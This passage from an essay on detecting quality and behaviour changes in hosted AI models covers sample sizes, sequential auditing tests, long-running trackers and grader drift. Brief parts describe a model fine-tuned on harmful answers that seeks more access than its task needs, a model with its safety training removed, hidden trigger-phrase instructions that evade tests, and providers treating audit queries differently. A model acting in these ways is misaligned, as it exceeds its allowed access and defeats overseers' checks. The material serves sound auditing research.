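The March version's 84% is harder to reconcile with the claim that it was only guessing, probably because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than half are even and roughly 95% have a prime factor below 30. The March version probably identified the easy composites and answered "prime" for the hard ones.

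The groups also disagreed about what counts as reasoning. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to the number's square root and said that none of them divides it. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor say the model was pretending, because it never did the divisions.

Their other main objection was to the code test, which counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as delivered. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. With only 50 problems, this 18-point gap could be chance (p is about 0.06, treating the two sets of answers as independent). The fall from 52% to 10% in code that ran as delivered is far too large to be chance.

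Formatting also explains at least part of the rise in GPT-4's score on multi-step questions, from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version often failed to use the format that the search software expected. In one example, it found the right answer, but the software returned an error message.

The study's finding that holds up best is that GPT-4 followed instructions differently in June. Asking the March version to think step by step raised its score on primes from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version scored about 51% with or without the request, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. But even this measure of instruction-following depends on strict scoring. In one test, the share of answers in the requested format fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised the first letter of its yes or no, although it still put the answer in square brackets as asked.

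Whether these changes made GPT-4 worse depends on the user. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was improving. For example, a model that refuses to answer survey questions is less useful to a pollster, but a company that runs a customer-service bot may prefer it.

### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the results by distinguishing a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Later, cheaper rounds of training shape the model's behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability, so one would expect an update to change behaviour a lot and capabilities much less. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a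 capability.

An auditor can show that a model has a capability by finding one prompt that brings it out, but failed prompts can't prove that the capability is gone, no matter how many the auditor tries. With different wording, the June version might have correctly tested whether numbers were prime.

The distinction between behaviour and capability also matters less to users than to researchers. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, a change in behaviour can break a product as thoroughly as a lost capability. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%, while a person copying the code by hand would have noticed no decline. It makes sense to report both the quality of the answers as delivered and their quality after reasonable repairs, such as stripping the formatting or rewording the prompt.

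In their slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list prompt sensitivity as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, since a score may reflect the prompt as much as the model. The usual remedy is to ask each question in several ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six wordings of each question in two of its three question sets, and found that a setting can matter even more than the wording.

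Kaplan trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested the model on other topics, such as whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers gave the acceptable reply 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference between the same two models was 1.2 points, well within the margin of error.

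In Kaplan's experiment on one small reasoning model with deliberately harmful training, an auditor who tested only the default setting would have found nothing wrong, but users who turned reasoning off to save money would have got a noticeably different model. The result may not carry over to large hosted models, but it is a good reason to audit quality at more than one level of reasoning effort.

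An average over many tasks can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

### How many answers it takes to find a small fall

Quality differences are often small. When Anthropic tested its length limit for Claude Code in April 2026, the worst result it reported was a drop of 3%. Suppose an outside auditor wants to detect a fall from 80% correct to 77%. The auditor uses a 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of answers needed in each period is:

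$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.80 and 0.77, the formula gives:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.160 + 0.177)}{0.0009} \approx 2{,}900$$

To have a good chance of detecting a three-point fall, the auditor needs about 2,900 independent answers from before the change and another 2,900 from after it. A 1.5-point fall would require roughly four times as many in each period. With only 200 answers per period, the auditor would detect a three-point fall about 11% of the time, and would have a good chance of detecting a fall only if it were about 12 points or more.

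The formula assumes different questions in each period. Using the same questions twice makes the comparison much more precise, because a question that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, adds nothing to the difference. Only the questions whose result flips add noise. If $c$ is the share of questions that flip and $d$ is the fall in accuracy, the auditor needs:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(c - d^2)}{d^2}$$

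The 2023 study gives a realistic value for $c$. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, the June version lost 8.2% of the questions and gained 4.0%. The true shares may be lower, because some changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another. With $c = 0.122$ and a three-point fall, the auditor needs about 1,060 questions instead of 2,900. If only 5% of the results flipped, about 430 would be enough.

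Some results differ between runs even when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey and got different answers to 2.8% of the questions. For the June version, the figure was 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, so most of that difference was not run-to-run noise. Running each question several times in each period and averaging the results reduces this noise. But ten answers to one question are weaker evidence than ten answers spread across ten questions, because an update may affect that one question in an unusual way. Kaplan therefore treats all six wordings of a question as a single piece of evidence.

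When an audit finds no change, its standard error shows how large a change it could have missed. At the 5% significance level, the smallest fall that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Kaplan recommends reporting this figure, and also comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to confirm that the measured difference is about zero. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, two showed a significant difference, as expected with a 5% error rate.

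### A test that allows repeated looks

These calculations assume that the auditor compares two periods once. An auditor who monitors a model will want to test again as answers come in, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the model has not changed and the auditor applies an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

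Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They call the task behavioural shift auditing.

In the baseline phase, the auditor sends prompts to a version of the model that has already passed its evaluations, and keeps the answers. A scoring function scores each answer between 0 and 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity. Later the auditor sends the same prompts to the current model, one at a time or in batches, and scores its answers the same way.

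The auditor also chooses a tolerance, $\epsilon$, the largest acceptable difference between the old and new scores. The null hypothesis is then that the scores differ by no more than $\epsilon$, rather than not at all. To measure the difference, the test trains a small neural network, $\phi$, to give high values to scores typical of the old model and low values to scores typical of the new one. The distance between the models is the largest gap that any network of the permitted kind could produce between its average value for the old scores and its average value for the new ones.

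As with the e-values in Stability Monitor, the evidence from each prompt multiplies a running total. Here the total is the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets on each prompt that the network can tell the old score, $b_t$, from the new one, $b'_t$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

If the tolerance is zero, the gambler's wealth grows by 6% when the network gives 0.10 to the old score and 0.04 to the new one, and shrinks by 6% when those values are swapped. The network has learned only from earlier prompts, so it can't adjust its bet to the answers it is about to see. If the model has not changed, the gains and losses cancel out on average. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ slightly reduces the gambler's wealth after every bet, so the gambler can expect to profit only if the difference exceeds the tolerance.

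The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the difference is within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. If a real change made the wealth grow by a typical 1% per prompt, the alarm would come after about 300 prompts.

In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. They took three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained away their safety behaviour, saving ten altered versions of each. Perspective API, a hosted scoring service, rated the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered ones. When the researchers compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

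They then tried a tolerance above zero on five versions of Llama 3 that had received further training on ordinary tasks. With the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test flagged all five every time. At 0.076, the distance of a deliberately "uncensored" version, it rarely flagged any. These distances are hard to interpret on their own, so it is sensible to base the tolerance on a familiar harmless difference. The most toxic version was one trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, which was more toxic than the uncensored version.

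In the last experiment, which tested translation, the researchers set the tolerance to the difference between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with a few worked examples. They then compared plain-prompted Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. The test found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. But Aya's translations were much better, scoring 0.297 on average against 0.168. Part of this gap may again have come from formatting, because Llama 3 sometimes added unnecessary English text. An alarm from this test therefore shows that the scored behaviour has changed by more than the auditor accepts, but the auditor still has to look at the scores to see in which direction.

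The method can't detect a change that the scoring function doesn't measure. It would also probably miss a rare, isolated change, such as a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a certain phrase appears. For a hosted model, the auditor has to collect the baseline in advance, since the old version may become unavailable on the day of the change.

### Audits that ran for weeks or months

Researchers began questioning ChatGPT at regular intervals soon after its release. *ChatLog* (2023) describes daily and monthly rounds of questions from 21 benchmarks. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5%.

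The largest later audit covered the 2024 US presidential election. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of more than 12,000 prompts. They spent over $33,000 and also used free credits from OpenAI and Google.

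They divided the questions by whether the news should affect the answers. The date of the election should not change from July to November, while the list of battleground states might. This gave them a way to separate changes in a model from changes in the world. They also sent the questions to models without internet access, which can't react to the news unless the provider updates them.

To compare thousands of free-form answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each list was from the average for the same question. The offline models showed sudden, lasting shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o. The clear explanation is that OpenAI's alias for the model moved from the May snapshot to the August one between 2 and 3 October.

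The September shifts are unexplained. The 3 September shift is especially odd because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, including at least two Claude models that the researchers requested by fixed snapshot. A change in the researchers' own software would be a simpler explanation than two competitors changing their election safeguards on the same day. The researchers switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, so they may also have edited other parts of the program then.

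Whatever its cause, the shift made little difference to quality in the example given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by gender both before and after 3 September. The later answer opened with an apology and was worded slightly differently. Both answers also expressed doubt that Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee, although the party had nominated her in August. Small differences like these were statistically clear because they persisted across many questions, but they had almost no practical importance.

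The audit included 32 maths, medical and general-knowledge questions with known answers, which the researchers asked every week. That is far too few to measure a small change in quality. If a model got 80% right, and its answers were independent from week to week, its score would have to fall by about 32 percentage points for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the change.

Two public trackers from 2026 concentrate on quality. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying a bird from a photograph, reading a transit map and decoding a simple cipher. The tracker sends them to 16 hosted models at 2 a.m. Eastern time, daily for most models and less often for the expensive ones. A program marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the stored one. A complete run costs about $50, and the researchers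 keep the questions private so they don't end up in training data.

Over two weeks in August 2026, every model's score rose and fell from day to day, enough to change the rankings, but none showed a consistent trend. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that some of the movement may come from changes to the models. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since a single answer moves a model's score by almost a point. The two DeepSeek models varied the most, but they can't process images and took only four of the eleven groups of tasks, so each of their answers counted nearly three times as much.

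Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score reached a record of almost 75% on 26 July and slipped the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had made changes to the model since its release. The researchers say these changes may have made the model worse. The evidence for this is weak, because a score that has just hit a record will usually be lower the next day even if nothing has changed, and OpenAI described the changes as improvements.

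*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports on LiveNerf, an open-source tracker built for the much narrower purpose of testing the common complaint that models get worse a few weeks after release. NinjaHawk put 2,336 difficult questions to Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 97% of them right every time or wrong every time, so those would reveal little about a small change. NinjaHawk kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and has run them every day since 24 September, along with 12 control questions, through a fixed version of Claude Code.

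| Period | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points |

The figures after the plus-or-minus signs are standard errors. Neither change met the threshold the author had set in advance. If each question ran once a day, a period has 780 answers. Treating them all as independent would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, and reusing the same questions lowers it to 1.8.

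By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, LiveNerf had a good chance of detecting a fall of about five points on its 78 questions, which are the ones where the model is most likely to slip. If only those questions were affected, a five-point fall on them would lower the score on all 2,336 by less than 0.2 points. So this is fairly good evidence that Opus 5.5 did not get noticeably worse at exam-style questions in its first month, but much weaker evidence about long programming sessions. Because the tracker uses a fixed version of Claude Code, it would also miss changes that arrive in a newer version of the program, as the lower default effort did in March 2026.

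Other studies have looked at behaviour instead of accuracy. Kaplan describes one by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Kaplan points out that neither this study nor the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 reports the smallest change it could have detected.

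### When the grader changes too

Exact matching works for a bird's name but not for an essay or a long conversation, so many auditors have another AI model grade the answers. If the grader is a hosted model, its provider may change it between rounds. Richter and colleagues used a hosted service to score toxicity, and Cen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to convert answers about the candidates into numbers.

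Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are good in both periods. At first the grader passes 95% of the good answers and, by mistake, 10% of the bad ones, so the measured score is 78%:

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.78$$

The grader's provider then releases an update that makes the grader slightly stricter, so it passes only 92% of the good answers. The measured score falls 2.4 points to 75.6%, although the audited model has not changed.

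An imperfect grader makes real changes look a little smaller, even if its biases stay the same in both periods. With the original grader, a true fall from 80% to 77% would show up as a fall of 2.55 points, because the grader misjudges some correct answers and some incorrect ones. Kaplan's claim that constant biases cancel out is therefore nearly right. If the grader changes between periods, it can show a difference when quality hasn't changed or hide a real one.

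Grader drift differs from grader noise. In Kaplan's experiments, the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same 600 replies. Adding questions reduces random error, but a grader that has become stricter is stricter on every question, so adding questions only makes the false difference look more certain.

The best protection against a changing grader is to save all the answers and grade the old and new ones together, in random order and without dates. Any change in the grader since the first round then affects both sets equally. If Cen and colleagues processed all their answers at the end, an earlier update to GPT-4o mini would not have mattered. The auditor can also use an open-weight grader and keep a copy of its weights, as Kaplan did with Llama 3.3 70B, or have people grade a few hundred answers once and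 include those answers in every round to check whether the grader's scores for them change.

Exact matching avoids grader drift, but it brings back the formatting problem from 2023. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often added an explanation when told to give only the answer, and the program marked those responses wrong. This may be why Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on the simple ciphers, when a human reader might have passed many more of its answers. An update that made the model briefer could sharply raise its score without making it better at decoding.

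Fixed tests can also be wrong. SWE-Bench Pro grades programming tasks by running tests on the finished code. When OpenAI checked its 731 public tasks, an automated review flagged 200 (27.4%) as broken, and human reviewers identified 249. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but the automated review left only 72.6% of tasks unflagged, so some of their passes must have been on flagged tasks. On those tasks, gaining or losing a point may have little to do with the quality of the code.

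## How much of the search-engine method carries over to hosted AI models?

Someone auditing a Google core update knows when the update began but can't stop the web from changing at the same time. With a hosted model, the auditor can keep every question the same but usually doesn't know whether or when the model changed. The table compares the two settings and has a separate column for AI products that search the web, which have most of the difficulties of both.

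| Condition | Search engine, core update | Model without web search | AI product that searches the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Google announces a start and an end | Usually unknown | Usually unknown |
| Moving web | Changes daily | Mostly absent | Changes daily |
| Output noise | Modest between identical searches | Often large, but repeats are cheap | Large, from both the search and the writing |
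| Comparison series | Another engine | Fixed snapshot, local model or another provider's model | The same model without search, or with fixed pages |
| Personalisation and staged rollouts | Location, history, live experiments | Few through an API, more in an app | All of these |
| Quality measure | Ratings of pages or sites | Answer keys and graders | Both the answer and its sources |
| Confirmation | Dates, but few details | Rare and late, sometimes detailed | Rare |

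### Steady questions, unknown dates

In a search audit, the quality of the results depends on the web as well as the ranking. If a model answers without searching, the web drops out of the formula:

$$Y = f(M, q, u) + \varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is everything the provider serves, from the weights to the system prompt, and the other letters mean the same as before. A search auditor never sees the old ranking applied to the new web, but a model auditor doesn't need an equivalent comparison because the old and new systems answer the same questions. Apart from noise, any difference between rounds must come from the service or from the auditor's own equipment. None of the audits around Google's updates had this large advantage.

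The GardenBench tracker uses this advantage. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues send each model exactly the same data every day, and nearly all the answers can be worked out from the prompt or general knowledge. One exception is "What date is it today?", whose correct answer changes daily.

Speed can also affect the scores. GardenBench counts an answer as wrong if it takes more than five minutes, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of its tasks. If the provider's servers became busier, the model's score would fall even if it would eventually have given the same answers. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tasks, scored 20 percentage points apart with GPT-5.4, and a longer time limit closed the gap.

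The same work found faults in roughly 30% of Terminal-Bench's tasks, and repairing them raised accuracy by more than 10 points. An auditor who switched to the repaired version halfway through an audit would see accuracy rise even if the provider had changed nothing. It is safer to run both versions side by side for a while and treat results from the repaired one as a new series.

The main disadvantage is not knowing when a change happened. If an auditor has 60 daily rounds and the provider has announced a date, a jump on that date has to be about 2.0 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the jump could have happened on any of the 60 days, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. The auditor then needs more than twice as many answers to keep an 80% chance of detecting a change of a given size. This correction is somewhat too strict because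 neighbouring dates share most of their data, but some correction is still needed. The auditor will also tend to overestimate the change, because choosing the date with the largest jump favours dates where chance made the jump look larger.

An auditor can avoid this problem by using different data to date the change and to measure its effect. A cheap detection test, such as log-probability tracking, can supply the date. The auditor then compares scores on a separate set of quality questions before and after that date. Because those scores were not used to choose the date, the ordinary threshold of 2.0 standard errors applies again.

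This works only if the auditor was already asking the quality questions before the change, so the audit has to run continuously, which takes money and patience. Chauvin and colleagues describe an earlier tracker, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A date inferred from the outputs is also weaker evidence about the cause than an announced date. Google's announcement is independent of the auditor's data, so a shift that coincides with it gives some reason to suspect the update. A detection test only shows when the outputs changed. The auditor still has to match that date to independent evidence, such as a changelog entry, and if they search enough changelogs, they will find a coincidental match for almost any date.

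Auditors of hosted models sometimes know the date of a change. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that OpenAI's update of 6 August 2026 changed how Sol behaved in ChatGPT but not in the API. An auditor who had been sending the same questions to both could have used the API answers as a comparison series. But that week OpenAI also made a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for users on the Free and Go plans. An audit run from a free account with the default model might have measured the switch to Luna instead of the change in Sol.

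### Accounts, rollouts and confirmation

Requests through an API carry no search history and, unless the auditor adds them, no earlier messages. In an app, what a user gets can depend on their plan, the memory feature and any experiment that includes their account.

Staged rollouts, which Anthropic has promised for risky changes to Claude Code, complicate before-and-after comparisons. An auditor with one account would see a sudden shift on the day that account got the change, while an auditor averaging results over many accounts would see a gradual shift.

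A staged rollout can help an auditor measure a change. Suppose an auditor asks the same questions from ten accounts, and on Tuesday four of them switch to a new version while the other six stay on the old one. If the provider chose the accounts at random, comparing the two groups that day is much better than comparing Tuesday with Monday, and it comes close to the side-by-side comparison that Google can make internally. Ten accounts may be too few to measure a small effect, though.

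Google's notices confirming search changes give an auditor little more than dates, while Anthropic's report on Claude Code came late but explained how each fault worked. Most suspected changes to hosted models have no such report. A provider could also recognise audit queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones.

### Three possible comparison series

Comparing two search engines makes sense because both draw on the same web. Scores from two models that don't search have much less in common, mainly the auditor's questions, software and grader. The best comparison for these models therefore depends on which explanation the auditor wants to rule out.

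A fixed snapshot from the same provider is the best control for testing whether an alias has moved. Suppose accuracy falls by six points on the alias and by four on the snapshot it used to point to. The shared four-point drop probably comes from the provider's servers or the auditor's own software, and the other two points from the alias now pointing to a different model. Difference-in-differences subtracts the shared drop to isolate the effect of the alias moving, but this can understate the loss to the alias's users, which may be up to six points.

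The subtraction can hide a serious fault. If a serving fault like Anthropic's in 2025 lowered the scores of the alias and the snapshot equally, the difference between them would be zero. The same happens in search if the comparison engine buys its results from Google. An auditor should report both series as well as the difference.

Some evidence suggests that snapshots stay fixed. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` between June and December 2025, although they could have missed small changes because their alarm threshold was high.

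An auditor can also run an open-weight model on their own machine as a control. The auditor knows that its weights, software and settings have not changed, so any change in its scores must come from the audit itself. The researchers who questioned models during the 2024 election could have used a control on 3 September, when several Claude and GPT models shifted at once. If the local model had shifted too, that would have suggested that their own software was the cause. A control can also reveal a change in the grader, since a stricter grader would lower the local model's scores as well.

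A frozen local model can't show how the hosted model would have behaved without the change, because it has no busy hours or overloaded servers. ChatNoir, the fixed baseline in the affiliate-spam audit, had a similar weakness. A frozen baseline leaves out less when no web is involved, but it still leaves out everything that happens in the provider's data centre.

Another provider's model is the closest equivalent to a second search engine, and it is probably the weakest of the three. If both scores have a standard error of one point and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the subtraction adds noise and removes very little. The other model may also change. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a comparison endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing in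 any given month. At the higher rate found with border inputs, the chance is about 18%.

Other providers' models are still useful as a rough check. On the day in July 2026 when GPT-5.6 Sol slipped from its record score on GardenBench, Cohere's Command A+ fell behind two models it had beaten the day before. A change to Sol can't explain Command A+'s fall in rank, but ordinary variation could explain both movements. An auditor who had looked only at Sol might have missed how common such movements were.

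For an open-weight model, a second company that hosts the same weights makes a better comparison. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of also being one on another company's endpoint for the same model. Between different models, the ratio was only 1.07. An auditor can therefore reuse some of these sensitive prompts across hosts, but has to find new ones for a different model. If hosts make the same change at about the same time, as they may when a newer version of the model comes out, the comparison would miss it.

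### April 2026 with three daily series

The three Claude Code changes of spring 2026 are a good test of this reasoning because Anthropic later gave their dates and causes. A hypothetical auditor begins three daily series in February. In each, the auditor gives Claude Opus 4.6 the same set of two-part programming tasks, in which the second part depends on decisions made in the first.

The API series sends the tasks directly to the model with reasoning effort set to high and a system prompt that the auditor wrote. The fresh series opens a new Claude Code session with default settings and does both parts without a break. The resumed series also uses Claude Code, but the auditor leaves each session idle for 70 minutes between the parts. By Anthropic's dates, each series would have met these changes:

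| Period in 2026 | API | Fresh session | Resumed session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None | None | None |
| 4 to 25 March | None | Lower effort | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | None | Lower effort | Lower effort, deleted reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | None | None | Deleted reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None | None | None |
| 16 to 19 April | None | Length limit | Length limit |
| From 20 April | None | None | None |

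An auditor with only the fresh series would have missed the memory bug, no matter how many fresh sessions they ran. The problem would have seemed to end on 7 April, when the fresh results returned to normal, but it lasted three more days for people who resumed old sessions.

The auditor also needs to send several requests after the break, and they have to depend on the earlier reasoning. With only one short request, the bug could look the same as the single deletion that Anthropic intended. If the requests were unrelated to the earlier work, a model that no longer had the reasoning behind its last edit could still answer them well.

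The auditor would measure the bug's effect by subtracting the fresh series from the resumed one, after allowing for any gap between them before 26 March, since resumed sessions might always do slightly worse. Until 7 April, the lower effort setting complicates the estimate because a model that reasons less has less reasoning to lose. The bug operated alone only from 7 to 9 April, which gives three daily rounds.

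The length limit lasted only four rounds. An audit of ordinary size would easily have detected the shorter answers, but probably not the 3% fall that Anthropic measured.

Records of token use would have helped with the other two changes. Lower effort should have reduced the number of reasoning tokens, and the memory bug should have increased the number of input tokens the servers had to reprocess. These counts could show clearly that something had changed, but the auditor would still need the task scores to tell whether quality had fallen.

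All three series also have to stay on Opus 4.6. Claude Code's default effort for Opus 4.7 is "xhigh", a step above the default for other models. Moving the two Claude Code series to Opus 4.7 on its release day, 16 April, could have introduced a new model, a new effort setting and a new instruction at once.

With the model fixed, the pattern shows roughly where each fault was. The API series stays level throughout, so the weights are unlikely to be the cause. Both Claude Code series shift on 4 March, which suggests a cause in the product that affects every session. Only the resumed series shifts on 26 March, which suggests a cause in how the product handles old conversations. This assumes that API and Claude Code requests reach similar servers. If they don't, a server fault affecting only Claude Code would produce the same pattern as a change in the program.

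The pattern can't show why the results changed. The shift on 4 March could have come from lower effort, a new system prompt or a cheaper model doing part of the work. A fourth series, with the effort in Claude Code manually set to high, would have narrowed this down. If that series had stayed level while the default series fell, a lower default effort would have been the likely cause.

An auditor can sometimes do even better by keeping an old copy of the program. Anthropic delivered the fixes of 10 and 20 April in versions 2.1.101 and 2.1.116. An auditor could run the versions from before and after a fix side by side on the same day, which nobody outside Google can do with a core update. This would work only if the old version still ran and its behaviour did not depend on settings that Anthropic controls remotely.

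Even a perfect test of the program would not have revealed why Anthropic lowered the effort. Grok, xAI's model on the social network X, is a clearer example of the same limit. Chauvin and colleagues report three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached its users on X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor comparing Grok's answers could have detected the new behaviour but not determined which explanation was true.

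### When the AI product searches the web

AI products that search the web are the hardest to audit. The date of a change is usually unknown, the web itself keeps changing, as it does when auditing search engines, and the answers are much noisier than a list of search results. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, measured this noise in Perplexity, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT. Sielinski, who works at the company IQRush, sent each of them 200 questions a day for nine days on each of three subjects: bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear. ChatGPT wrote the questions, so they may differ from what real users ask.

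The sets of websites cited in answer to the same question on two different days typically had a Jaccard index of about 0.3 on Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 on SearchGPT and 0.5 on Perplexity. Ordinary Google results are far steadier. Nozzle found that 88.5% of sites remained from one check to the next, which gives an index of about 0.79 if the lists are equally long.

Changes to the cited pages explain little of this. Sielinski saved the text of each page and computed a checksum, a short code that changes if the text does, and most pages were the same from one day to the next. A new page could still have appeared elsewhere, or the product's search index could have changed. But in a separate test, Sielinski sent the running questions every ten minutes for about four hours, during which the web can't have changed much, and the share of SearchGPT's citations that went to the website Tom's Guide still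 ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

Suppose a website's share of SearchGPT's citations rises from 8% to 11% after an update. Sielinski argues that this could easily be noise, since the 95% intervals for most frequently cited sites on SearchGPT were 3 to 6 points wide. That is right for the wider intervals but too pessimistic for the narrower ones. If each estimate has an interval 6 points wide, the standard error of the difference is:

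$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{6}{3.92} \approx 2.2$$

If the confidence intervals are 6 points wide, a rise of 3 points is 1.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.17. If they are 3 points wide, the same rise is 2.8 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.006. The rise is significant at the 5% level when the intervals are narrower than about 4.2 points.

In the noisier case, the auditor would need roughly four rounds of 200 questions before the update and four after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. This estimate is too optimistic because it counts only the random variation within each round. On the first day, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%, but its average over the nine days was 0.5%. An auditor who had used the first day as the baseline would have reported a large fall, even after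 allowing for the interval.

Slow drift is also a problem. Sielinski compared daily rankings of the sites Gemini cited most for bird feeders. The correlation averaged 0.87 between neighbouring days but was only 0.69 between the first day and the last. Even without an update, a before-and-after comparison nine days apart will therefore show more change than one a day apart, so placebo comparisons must use dates the same distance apart as the real one.

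Other websites in the same product can serve as a comparison series, but their traffic may not move in parallel with that of the website being studied. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, made a similar comparison within the website of their company, Glasp. Their study, which Martinez also reviews, compared visits from ChatGPT to pages the company had changed with visits to pages it had left alone. This removed much of ChatGPT's own growth from the estimate. But the ratio of visits between the two groups had already doubled from July to October 2025, months before the company made its changes, so the groups were not moving in parallel. In the placebo tests, the largest false jump was a factor of about 1.9, slightly more than the estimated effect of 1.82.

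Auditors can regain some control by supplying the web pages themselves. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each. The six products had the same specifications but different descriptions and reviews, and the researchers froze the text before the test. They gave the links to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking. When they repeated the request with the same presentation, the two rankings of each brand's products had an average correlation of 0.85.

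The links have to be presented in exactly the same way each time, however. Pages written with one method came first for 59 of the 80 brands when ChatGPT received the links in one order, and for 75 when it received them in the reverse order. An auditor who let the order vary could mistake this 20-percentage-point difference for the effect of an update. Another company's model would also be a weak comparison, since any two of the three models chose the same top product for only about half to two thirds of the brands.

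An auditor could use frozen pages to adapt the three-series design to products that search. One series asks questions with web search turned off, another supplies the same frozen pages every day, and the third lets the product search freely. A shift in all three would point to a change in the model or its instructions. If answers changed in the frozen-page and free-search series but not with search turned off, the likely cause would be a change in how the product reads or ranks pages. If only the free-search answers changed, the product might have started choosing its sources differently, as Liu concluded that Google's AI Overviews did in September 2026, or the web might have changed. To tell those two apart, the auditor needs a comparison series that draws on the same web, as in an audit of ordinary search.
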